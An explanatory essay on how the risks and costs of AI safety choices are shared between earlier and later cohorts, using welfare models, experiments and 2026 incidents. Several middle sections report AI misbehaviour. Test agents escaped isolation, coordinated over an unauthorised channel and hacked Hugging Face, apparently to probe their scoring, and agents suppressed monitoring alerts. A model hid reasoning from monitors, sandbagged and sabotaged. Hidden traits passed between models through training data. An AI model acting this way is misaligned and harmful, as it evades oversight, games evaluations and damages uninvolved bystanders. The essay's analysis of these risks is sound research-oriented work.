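# How the risks and costs of AI safety decisions are shared between earlier and later cohorts

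## What does it mean for one cohort to carry the risk of another?

Releasing an AI system leaves some chance of harm. A developer can lower that chance by testing for longer, adding safeguards or holding the system back, but each of these costs money or postpones the benefits. Whoever decides how much of this to do also decides who lives with the remaining danger. The expense and delay fall mostly on people alive at the time, while the harm may come years later, to people who had no part in the decision. Similar choices arose long before AI. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what people owe to later generations, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* recounts, and a standard modern example is a natural-resource policy that leaves later generations at risk of having too few options.

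### Birth cohorts and deployment cohorts

A cohort is a group that encounters a technology in the same period. Members of a birth cohort were born in the same span of years, such as 2000 to 2009. Members of a deployment cohort use or belong to the same generation of AI systems. People who relied on OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus in 2025 were in one deployment cohort, and users of the models that replaced those systems are in another. A person therefore passes through many deployment cohorts while staying in one birth cohort for life. AI systems can also be members of a deployment cohort, because developers use each generation of models to help build the next.

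"Deployment cohort" is not an established term. Researchers seldom treat successive groups of AI users as parties with separate interests, and the ideas needed to do so are spread across several fields. The closest settled distinction comes from political philosophy. In *Intergenerational Justice Today*, Campos (2018) distinguishes young and old people who are alive at the same time from generations that never overlap. On this account, ordinary theories of justice can handle relations between young and old, but generations that never overlap need a theory of their own. Neighbouring deployment cohorts are mostly the same people a few years apart, so they are more like the young and old than like today's users and people born in 2150, who do not overlap.

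The Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022) says that in its field "the connection to the risk literature is rarely made", and the journal devoted a double issue to making that connection. In the second half, *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), Augustine Akah uses AI as the main example of a risk that people today cannot yet fully describe. Economists have approached the subject through models. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists earlier ones that range from an account of why richer societies spend a growing share of income on health to a calculation of how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a yearly chance of extinction. Only some of the economists on that list were writing about AI.

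### Catastrophe, hazard and margin

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a scale that a society could not readily absorb, for example if an AI model helped a small group to make and spread a new pathogen. There is no agreed threshold for such harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts it at more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or less tangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. SB 53, California's law on developers of the most advanced models, sets a much lower threshold. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it covers the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

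A probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments add no new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions (800 million deaths in one of them) produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Their own percentages are averages of the experts' personal beliefs, and they warn against reading them as frequencies.

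An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Extinction is the clearest case, but *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also counts a permanent dystopia, since humanity could not recover from it. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely used definition refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The editors of the Intergenerational Justice Review object that European intellectuals of 800 years ago would have described that potential quite differently, and prefer to speak of a breakdown so deep that survivors can barely meet their basic needs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) sets Ord's definition beside an older one from Bostrom, which covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth and so could include AI systems among the victims. For the sharing of risk, the important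 distinction is whether humanity goes extinct, because only then are there no later cohorts to inherit the damage.

A hazard rate is the chance that a harm occurs in a given period if it has not occurred before. Bostrom's example is the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is roughly 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, they could expect to live about 1/0.0007, or 1,400, more years. An AI example is the chance that somebody uses an available model for a devastating cyberattack this year, given that nobody has yet. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the chance of getting through *n* periods unharmed is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of getting through fifty years unharmed is 61%.

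A continuing risk, often called a "state risk" in the literature, recurs in every period that a condition lasts. A model that anyone may download and run creates one, because misuse stays possible for as long as copies circulate. A one-off risk, often called a "step" or "transition" risk, comes with a single step, such as the first release of a new kind of system. The EA Forum entry *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest one-off risk among the threats to humanity's survival. According to the entry, a continuing risk adds up with every year of exposure, which is a reason to end it soon. The size of a one-off risk does not generally depend on how long the step takes, so it gives no default reason to hurry or delay. Bostrom compares the launch of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to heart surgery, where the patient faces a small risk every day without the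 operation and a single large risk during it. A cohort that takes a one-off risk of extinction also takes it for every later cohort.

A safety margin is the gap kept between the risk judged tolerable and the risk a system is estimated to pose, to allow for error in the estimate. If a developer would tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of some catastrophe but releases a model only when its estimate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, the margin is a factor of ten. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of meeting duties under the AI Act, promise to keep a safety margin. The wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires the margin to allow for gains in a model's capability after the assessment, tests that failed to draw out what the model could do, and safeguards that people manage to get around. It sets no figure and requires only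 that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

Safety investment means spending money or effort, or accepting delay, now to make a later catastrophe less likely or less severe, such as by holding back a finished model for six more months of testing. Saeri and colleagues observe that a developer that does this alone loses ground to its competitors, while society as a whole benefits from the added safety. Some of the people who benefit may not be born yet.

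### Who can carry the risk

The first cohort includes present users and bystanders, who never chose to use an AI system but whose employer, bank or government did, or who live where its effects spread. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues rated each group's vulnerability to 24 risks on a five-point scale. The median rating for both users and bystanders was 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, while developers of general-purpose models typically got 3 or 4 and companies that supply computing power mostly got 2. For responsibility, developers and governments got 4 or 5 and bystanders got 2 or 3. So risk already passes from one group to another within a single cohort. However, the experts were looking five years ahead, so their ratings provide very little information about people further in the future.

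Later users, many of whom are alive now, will use systems built on today's and live with whatever today's systems have changed. Present decisions also affect whether people not yet born will exist, how many of them there will be and who they will be (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Of the other risk bearers on the list, only later AI systems depend on present decisions in this way.

Later AI systems may pass on a fault inherited from an earlier model and so harm people. They may also be harmed themselves, if some AI systems turn out to have welfare. Hardly anyone has tried to measure harm to AI systems. Saeri and colleagues asked experts about risks to AI welfare, but their scale of harms had no category for harm to an AI system. They told the experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights, which the experts found hard to do, and the main charts omit the answers. Bostrom counts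 digital minds with moral status among the "arcane" matters that he considers important but sets aside.

### A worked example

Suppose five cohorts live one after another, each with 100 units of welfare. During the first cohort's time, there is a one-off 2% chance that all five cohorts lose everything. A safety measure would cut that chance to 1%, but it would lower welfare by 1.5 units, and only the first cohort would bear that loss.

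Without the measure, each cohort can expect 0.98 × 100 = 98 units. With it, each later cohort can expect 99, and the first cohort can expect 99 − 1.5 = 97.5.

| | Without the measure | With the measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cohort | 98 | 97.5 | −0.5 |
| Each of the four later cohorts | 98 | 99 | +1 |
| All five together | 490 | 493.5 | +3.5 |

The measure requires the first cohort to give up 1.5 units of welfare and produces five units of expected welfare, one for each cohort. The gains to two cohorts would be enough to justify it. But the first cohort, which makes the decision, expects to end up half a unit worse off, so it has a reason to refuse what is best for the five together. This is true even if it bears the others no malice and knows every figure in the table. For its own sake, it would agree to give up at most one unit, while the five together should be willing to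 give up as many as five.

Contemporaries could solve this problem with a deal. If each later cohort gave the first 0.2 units, the first would end up with about 98.3 and the others with about 98.8, so all five would have more than the 98 they started with. Three asymmetries between earlier and later cohorts obstruct such a deal, and they recur wherever people share risk across time.

Later cohorts cannot vote on the measure. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the living can set back the interests of people in the remote future, who have no comparable power over the living. It adds that this imbalance is permanent, whereas power among contemporaries shifts from one group to another. Jörg Tremmel, chief editor of the Intergenerational Justice Review, has proposed a "future branch" of democratic government to represent future citizens in lawmaking. Living people would still have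 to staff it, and could presumably abolish it.

Later cohorts also can't bargain with earlier ones or repay them. Campos lists this lack of exchange between generations that do not overlap as a separate feature from the imbalance of power. Some philosophers reply that reciprocity can be indirect, so a generation that has received something from its predecessors may owe something to its successors, and a contributor need not be among those who finally benefit. That may give the first cohort a moral reason to contribute, but it doesn't change the 97.5 figure.

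Extinction also makes it impossible to compensate later cohorts. Courts and insurers deal with ordinary accidents by moving money to the people harmed, which works only if some of them or their heirs are alive to receive it. Some compensation is possible after catastrophes that leave survivors, though the loss of a million lives would strain any fund.

All three asymmetries are matters of degree for deployment cohorts. Someone who uses AI today and expects to use it in ten years can vote now with those later years in mind, and may still be alive to collect damages. They hold in full for people not yet born. Present AI systems, like future ones, do not vote or sign contracts.

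### Whose welfare goes into the total

Whether the measure is justified also depends on whether all five rows belong in the sum. A person-affecting view judges an act by its effects on people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. If extinction would prevent everyone in the four later cohorts from being born, their missing welfare is a loss to nobody, the comparison shrinks to 98 against 97.5, and the first cohort does no wrong by refusing. If the later cohorts are instead people already alive, moving through successive generations of AI, the same view counts every row and favours the measure. Bostrom adopts a version that counts only existing people. On that version, the roughly 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes weigh heavily against delaying an AI that might prevent them. In a reply under the LessWrong post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter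 who appears to be Bostrom declined to defend this stance as the correct one and suggested that it might be part of a fuller view.

On an impersonal view, an outcome is better the more good it contains, whoever enjoys it, so the welfare of possible future people counts even if they would exist under only one of the choices. The comparison is then 490 against 493.5, and the first cohort ought to accept the loss, at least if a unit in the fifth period weighs as much as a unit in the first. Anyone who discounts the future will dispute that condition. Extinction becomes by far the worst outcome, because it removes every later cohort at once. The view also avoids the non-identity problem, which is that a choice that changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists hold that a plausible ethics for relations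 between generations must be impersonal or must combine impersonal and person-affecting considerations. A combined view still needs a weight for possible people. In the example that weight can be quite small, since the measure makes up for the first cohort's loss once the four later cohorts together count for half a unit, an eighth of their full weight.

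## How does releasing an AI system move risk onto later cohorts?

In the five-cohort example, one decision set the same risk for every cohort. A real release also changes what later cohorts inherit, such as the services they rely on, the copies of models in circulation and the methods available for checking new models. Incident reports and experiments from 2025 and 2026 document some of these changes well, but the case for others rests on little more than a plausible chain of causes.

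### Dependence grows while safety work waits

A developer that releases a system with known gaps in its safeguards usually plans to close them later. Meanwhile, customers build products on the system, reorganise their staff around it and let older methods lapse, which makes the system harder to withdraw or slow down. A repair that would have delayed the first users by a few months may interrupt services that later users can't do without, so later users have a stronger reason to leave the gap open.

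There is little direct evidence for the whole chain, but parts of it are visible in software. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, by mid-2026 Anthropic's coding tool accounted for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes to code) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Inside Anthropic, human review became the slowest step because Claude produced code faster than people could check it. A company in that position has to slow down, check less carefully or give the checking to AI. If it checks less carefully, any flaws it misses stay in the code for whoever maintains it next. The figures show heavy use and a shortage of reviewers, but not how many flaws got through.

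Methods for testing models also struggle to keep up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, finds that models take only months to master evaluations that their designers expected to stay difficult for years. The report adds that rules for governing AI are struggling to keep pace too. A later cohort may therefore depend on a system whose last informative test is well out of date.

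Late safety work disrupts more people after a model is released than before. In August 2026 OpenAI set its strictest security requirements for work on Astra, its most capable model, and kept many training and evaluation jobs on hold until engineers could move them to more secure environments. Astra was not yet on sale, so the delay mostly affected the company itself. If OpenAI had done the same work a year after the release, customers would have had to wait as well.

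### Releases that nobody can undo

A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards, block an abusive customer or switch the model off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, because anyone with suitable computers can then run the model. The company can still post a corrected version, but it can't make people install it or delete the copies they have.

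Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of catastrophe in every year that people can use it. If the developer withdraws it after two years, the total chance is about 2%. If the developer publishes the weights and copies circulate for twenty years, the total is about 18%, and most of that risk falls on people who were not using AI, or were not alive, at the time of publication. In practice, the annual chance would change. Cheaper computing and better software could let more people do more harm with the same weights, while improved defences could make an old model almost useless to an attacker.

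The danger also depends on how capable published models are. Stanford HAI put the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight one in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Those figures appear to come from a leaderboard where people vote for the answers they prefer, which is weak evidence about a model's capacity for harm. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns more directly that open models will soon match systems that have already broken into another company's computers. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells access to closed models, but a gap of a few percent makes the warning believable.

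The permanence of published weights also helps defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, its engineers tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The engineers instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). No supplier can take that model away from them. Later cohorts will inherit published weights that both attackers and defenders can use. Whether the harm or the benefit is greater depends on which side gains more from a model of a given strength.

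### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Developers use existing models to write code for new ones, produce their training data and grade their answers. An unnoticed fault in the old model can pass to the new one through any of these jobs. Human reviewers may catch it, but they see a smaller share of the work as AI does more of it.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic cautions that its own models made the ratings. The 26% figure is probably a better guide to how much later models could inherit Claude's faults than the share of code Claude writes, which is 80%, because much code is routine and a person may still have decided what it should do. Neither percentage shows that a fault has passed from one Claude model to another.

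Experiments on "subliminal learning" test whether that can happen through training data that looks harmless. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with small open models. The researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers made up of numbers and separators, and trained a "student" on 10,000 of them. The student started as the same model but never saw the instruction about the animal. The researchers then tested its animal preference with 50 prompts, 100 times each. In one version of the experiment, the student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% afterwards.

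Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found it only with LoRA, which saves computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small correction to them. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be, and the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks (8 for cats and 64 for eagles). The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. The student that scored 50.4% had the same system prompt in training and in the test. When the researchers left the prompt out of the test, the score fell to 12.9%.

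Other experiments give stronger evidence of the effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences, a hundred times as many as Nief and colleagues. After training, a student from the teacher's model family named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers. A student from another family did so in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. A developer that trains each model on the output of others in the same family therefore seems more exposed to the effect than one that trains on a rival's output.

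Removing suspicious examples may not help. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random from its overall distribution, which destroyed any pattern in their order. In small models, 40% to 92% of the effect remained. When the researchers instead changed which numbers were common, the effect fell almost to the control level in five of six comparisons. The preference was apparently encoded in how often the teacher chose each number, which nobody could see by inspecting one list at a time.

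*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an AI judge can also pass on its preference for an animal through the scores it gives a student's answers. The study established this effect in 18 of 48 settings, always in the direction of the judge's preference, and the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the score on which two judges differed. Many of the other settings had just as many repeated runs, so a lack of data cannot explain every case where the effect was not established.

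These experiments mostly use small models that prefer cats or wolves. They show that a trait can get past a filter that removes every visible sign of it, but they don't estimate how often a dangerous trait passes from a commercial model to its successor.

### Weaker tools for oversight

Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. In mid-2025 several OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo recalled when Astra came out.

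OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that chain-of-thought monitoring works less well on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes carried out an act of sabotage undetected.

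OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to hide, and says it has seen no sign of secret messages concealed in ordinary text. It also judges Astra better aligned, meaning more inclined to do what its developers intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This drop is good for present users if the flags were based on what the model did. If they were based partly on its chain of thought, some of the drop may have occurred because Astra reveals less there.

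The concern for later cohorts is the precedent Astra sets. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of its work without written steps. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors taking the technique further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. If competitors did go further, the first cohort would have gained a more efficient model, while later cohorts would have stronger models and one less way to check them.

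This is a forecast about what competitors will do, but there are signs of a wider trend. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two company reports that the state cites. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise. If so, a developer that relies on today's monitors to justify its next release would have a smaller safety margin than it thinks.

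### Bystanders and the cost of testing

Testing is meant to protect the people who will use a system later, but it can endanger people who are not involved in the test. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents on difficult hacking exercises to learn what its models could do and what safeguards they would need. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than publicly released models. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face.

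METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had exercises that were impossible to complete. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools that it describes as often unreliable, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from the report. The broad account is probably sound, but METR's explanation of the agents' motives is less certain.

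Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, was the first to bear the clean-up costs. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the attack to the police. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens, which spread the work to people even further from the test. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had asked OpenAI for $100mn of computing power and full records of what the agents did. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by 27 July.

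In this case, risk moved in an unusual direction, from later users to an earlier bystander. Later users stood to gain from safeguards that the exercises would inform, but a test that went wrong harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. A rule that only required more testing before release would protect later cohorts partly by putting such bystanders at risk, unless it also required the tests to be secure.

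Risk also passed forward within weeks. OpenAI says that in late May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the team's observations were, and the exercises resumed once engineers had repaired the system. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blames a culture that puts growth before safety. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling out one company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

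Outsiders may also be unable to tell how often such incidents happen. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 times it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean a successful attack, and no court has yet tested the allegation. If it is true, companies in Hugging Face's position had little basis for deciding how much to spend on protecting themselves.

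### When AI also does the safety work

Leaving work to a later cohort can be fair, because that cohort may have better tools. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher on existential risk, has analysed this through the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make a system safe as well as capable. The tax can change as AI improves. Automation speeds up capability work, so new systems that need safeguards arrive faster, but it can also speed up work on safeguards. Whether the burden grows depends on which kind of work speeds up more.

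Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 on safety and 80 on capability, and this split is just enough to keep each new system safe. AI then makes the capability researchers four times as productive and the safety researchers twice as productive. With the same split, each new system would get half as much safety work as before. To restore the old ratio, the laboratory would have to move about 13 people from capability to safety, for a total of about 33. If AI instead made the safety researchers four times as productive and the capability researchers twice as productive, about 11 safety researchers would be enough.

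The evidence so far is mixed. Hugging Face had AI agents go through more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. METR also delegated much of its analysis to AI, but couldn't fully trust the results. Anthropic's shortage of human reviewers suggests that checking work may be harder to automate than producing it. If so, the laboratory needs closer to 33 safety researchers than 11, and a cohort that puts off safety work in the hope of cheaper labour may leave its successors with higher costs.

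A problem that will arise only with much stronger models can reasonably wait for better tools, but a flaw in a system that millions of people already use does harm during the wait. Tools developed from that system may also have the same flaw.

### The Climb to Armageddon argument

Preventing harm to an early cohort may itself expose a later one to something worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask the reader to imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, and will only let her climb to a height from which the fall could kill her, so a friend should refuse. The three philosophers argue that safety measures may do the same for AI. Their argument has four premises:

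1. A safety failure will occur at some point. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be at its first failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If an action is expected to make things worse, nobody should take it.

It follows that nobody should provide the safety measures. The premises do not require every later failure to be worse than every earlier one, only that it be worse on average. Suppose a failure is certain within three years, and the harm it would do grows tenfold each year. A safety measure makes an early failure less likely:

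| Year of first failure | Harm | Chance without the measure | Chance with the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 20% |
| 2 | 10 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 100 | 10% | 50% |
| Expected harm | | 13.6 | 53.2 |

The measure cuts the danger in the first year by two thirds but roughly quadruples expected harm. If each year is a cohort, the first has made itself safer by putting the third in more danger.

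This result depends heavily on the premise that failure is certain. If the measure also gives some chance of avoiding failure altogether, and the timing in the table still applies when failure does occur, then expected harm is lower with the measure once the overall chance of failure drops below about 26%. Cappelen and colleagues call people who hope for this kind of success optimists, and doubt that safety can improve fast enough. Every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment. Preventing harm takes increasing precision, while causing it does not. Even if AI's powers to protect and to harm grew at the same pace, a brief lapse in protection would do more damage the later it came.

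Those are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make one certain. The philosophers' argument is strongest if possible harm grows without limit, because safety would then have to come ever closer to perfection. They concede in a footnote that if harm has a maximum, the argument holds only until a failure might cause that much harm. Once a failure could kill everyone, postponing it further would give more cohorts a chance to live without making it any deadlier. They doubt that extinction is the maximum, since an AI could also keep people alive to torture them.

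Another group of replies, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, concerns what happens before and after the first failure. People may learn from the failure, or AI may do enough good beforehand to outweigh it. Or worse disasters may be coming anyway, in which case it makes sense to prevent the smaller ones. For example, someone who can save a village from a terrorist should do so even if the terrorist will go on to destroy a town and a city. Cappelen and colleagues answer that institutions learn slowly, that estimates of AI's total benefits are speculative, and that the larger disasters may not be coming, or the smaller one might have prompted precautions against them. They accept that the last case needs careful weighing.

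The Hugging Face attack is a modest test of the reply about learning, though it fell far short of a failure by their definition. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and tightened its security. According to California's complaint, another agent nevertheless escaped its restrictions on 20 September and reached an outside chatbot. The company detected this within minutes, whereas in July the agents had been active for days before an alert led to their discovery. But the training run continued for two more hours before anyone stepped in. OpenAI seems to have learned something, though incompletely, from an accident that did fairly little harm.

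The remaining reply is mitigation, which means limiting the damage when a failure comes, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues object that repairing harm is often harder than preventing it. They add that mitigation can delay failures or spread them over a wider range of dates, so that the later failures add more harm than the earlier ones avoid. But they allow that handles fixed to the rock might be a great idea, because the climber could use them to climb safely and grab them as she fell. Many AI safeguards look more like handles than chalk. For example, a secure test environment makes an escape less likely and limits how far an agent can get.

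The argument is therefore most worrying for measures that make AI look safe enough to expand without limiting what a failure could do. For example, the philosophers describe how a good safety record could attract funding, which would speed up the arrival of more dangerous systems. They think the argument might support policies that would stop the development of such systems, including a ban on certain kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware. They do not urge people to let early disasters happen.

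### How a pause can push risk later

Pausing the training of larger models may also move risk onto later cohorts. Under the "overhang" argument against a pause, chips and algorithms may keep improving in the meantime. When training resumes, developers would be able to use several years of improvements at once, and society would have to cope with a sudden jump in capability.

Suppose that the computing power available for the largest training run doubles every year, and that better algorithms also double what each unit of it can achieve. Without a pause, each year's model has four times the effective computing power of the last. After a two-year pause in training, the first new model has 16 times as much as its predecessor, and nobody has had the chance to discover faults by using a model of intermediate strength. The pause spares people at its start a risk but leaves those at its end facing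 a larger one-off risk with less experience.

The size of the jump depends on how much a pause slows the growth of computing power and the improvement of algorithms. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they could not use them for training, and researchers discover some improvements to algorithms only by training large models. If both rates of growth fell to 25% a year, the first model after a two-year pause would have about 2.4 times the effective computing power of its predecessor, a smaller step than in a normal year. An agreement could also limit the first training run after the pause and let later ones grow in stages. Two years of safety research might also leave people better prepared for one large step than they would have been for two small ones in quick succession.

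A pause by one company raises a different problem, because its competitors keep going. By the time it resumes, they may have released models like the ones it held back, and it may have lost its influence over how safe those models are. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development, The Next Web reported. Verification could stop competitors from training in secret, but to prevent an overhang it would also have to cover the build-up of chips. Progress in algorithms is even harder to observe.

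## Why might each cohort take more or less risk than is best for all?

In the five-cohort example, everyone knew how large the danger was. With a new technology, people often learn whether it is dangerous only by using it, so one cohort's risky use of it changes what the next cohort believes. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, modelled this problem for cohorts that care only about themselves. His examples of such technologies include AI, risky biological research and geoengineering, but the mathematics is not specific to AI. Depending on the conditions, his cohorts take too much risk, too little, or exactly the right amount.

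### A trial that informs the next cohort

Each cohort lives for two periods, young in the first and old in the second, so one young cohort and one old cohort are always alive. The young choose between a risky technology and a safe one. For AI, the safe choice could mean waiting to make systems more capable until people understand the dangers better.

The risky technology gives the young a private benefit *s*. If it is good, it never causes a catastrophe. If it is bad, each period of use has a chance λ of causing one, in which case both living cohorts lose 1 unit for that period. Nobody knows whether the technology is good or bad, but everyone assigns the same probability *p* to its being bad. Because λ is larger than *s*, no cohort would use a technology it knew to be bad, so a single catastrophe ends its use permanently.

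A period of use without a catastrophe is reassuring. By Bayes' rule, the belief falls from *p* to

*p*′ = *p*(1 − λ) / (1 − *p*λ).

The numerator is the chance that the technology is bad but happened to do no harm, and the denominator is the total chance of no harm, whether the technology is good or bad. If the young choose the safe technology, nobody learns anything, so *p* stays the same.

Let *s* be 0.05, λ be 0.2 and *p* be 0.3. Using the technology then exposes the young to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in expected damage for a benefit of 0.05. A cohort that considers only its own period uses the technology if *p* is below *s*/λ = 0.25, so the first cohort refuses. If two cohorts used it anyway and no catastrophe occurred, *p* would fall to 0.255 and then to 0.215, which is low enough for later cohorts to use it. But the two trials together carry a 10.8% chance of catastrophe, and neither cohort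 has a reason to take its share of that risk for the others. Because the first cohort refuses, *p* stays at 0.3 and every later cohort refuses too, even if the technology is good.

### Why the young may gamble or hold back

The young also have to think about their old age, when they will get no benefit from the technology but could still suffer from a catastrophe that the next cohort causes. This concern can lead them to take either more risk or less.

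The young may gamble because they expect the next cohort to gamble anyway. Suppose *p* is 0.3 and the discount factor δ, the weight people give the next period relative to the present one, is 0.9. If the young abstain and their successors don't, the young can expect to lose 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054 in old age. If they use the technology themselves, they can expect to lose 0.010 now and 0.043 later, 0.053 in all. The later loss is smaller because a bad technology might already have caused a catastrophe, which would have stopped the next cohort from using it. So the young do slightly better by using the technology first and taking the benefit. They also ignore the harm to people who are already old, which makes them more willing to gamble than they should be.

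The young may hold back because a successful trial would encourage the next cohort to use the technology. At *p* = 0.24, using it brings an expected net gain of 0.002 in the current period. But suppose the next cohort would refuse at 0.24 and accept after one successful trial, which would lower *p* to 0.202. The young would then face an expected loss of about 0.035 in old age if their own trial succeeded, so they refuse.

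This second effect is an informational externality: one cohort's choice changes what others know, and the cohort does not fully account for the consequences. A clean trial would also help every later cohort decide better, but the young give that benefit no weight. Pitsuwan also analyses a version in which a catastrophe harms only the cohort that causes it, to separate this effect from the damage that cohorts do to one another. With the same figures, selfish cohorts use the technology up to *p* = 0.25, while a planner who cares about all cohorts would use it up to 0.48.

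### When selfish cohorts match a planner

Pitsuwan looks for rules that no cohort would want to break as long as the others keep them. He proves that every such rule that stays the same over time and depends only on the current belief has the form "use the technology if *p* is at or below a certain threshold". The highest possible threshold is *s*/[λ(1 − δλ)]. The lowest is the larger of *s*/[λ(1 + δ(1 − λ))] and *s*(1 − λ)/[λ(1 − *s*)]. With the example's figures, cohorts could settle on any threshold from 0.211 to 0.305, depending on what they expect of one another. But if everyone knows which cohort will be last, the only possible threshold is 0.25. The last cohort has no successors, so it considers only its own period, and the same reasoning then applies to each cohort before it.

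The planner adds up the welfare of all cohorts, giving each period δ times the weight of the one before. Its threshold is

(*s*/λ) × (δλ + 1 − δ) / (δ*s* + 2(1 − δ)),

where the 2 appears because a catastrophe hits both the young and the old. In the example this is 0.286, which is within the range on which selfish cohorts could settle. They could therefore behave exactly as the planner would wish without caring about anyone else. They could also settle on 0.25 and reject a technology worth trying, or on 0.305 and use one that the planner would reject. Which of these real people would choose is a question for laboratory experiments on cooperation between generations.

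A match is possible only for certain discount factors:

| Discount factor δ | Possible thresholds for selfish cohorts | Planner's threshold | Selfish cohorts take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.211 to 0.291 | 0.173 | too much risk |
| 0.90 | 0.211 to 0.305 | 0.286 | too much, too little or the right amount |
| 0.95 | 0.211 to 0.309 | 0.407 | too little risk |

An impatient planner cares mostly about the immediate damage to the two living cohorts, and the young ignore half of that damage. A patient planner puts more weight on what all later cohorts would learn. As δ approaches 1, the planner becomes willing to try almost any technology, because knowledge that is useful forever outweighs a catastrophe that lasts one period.

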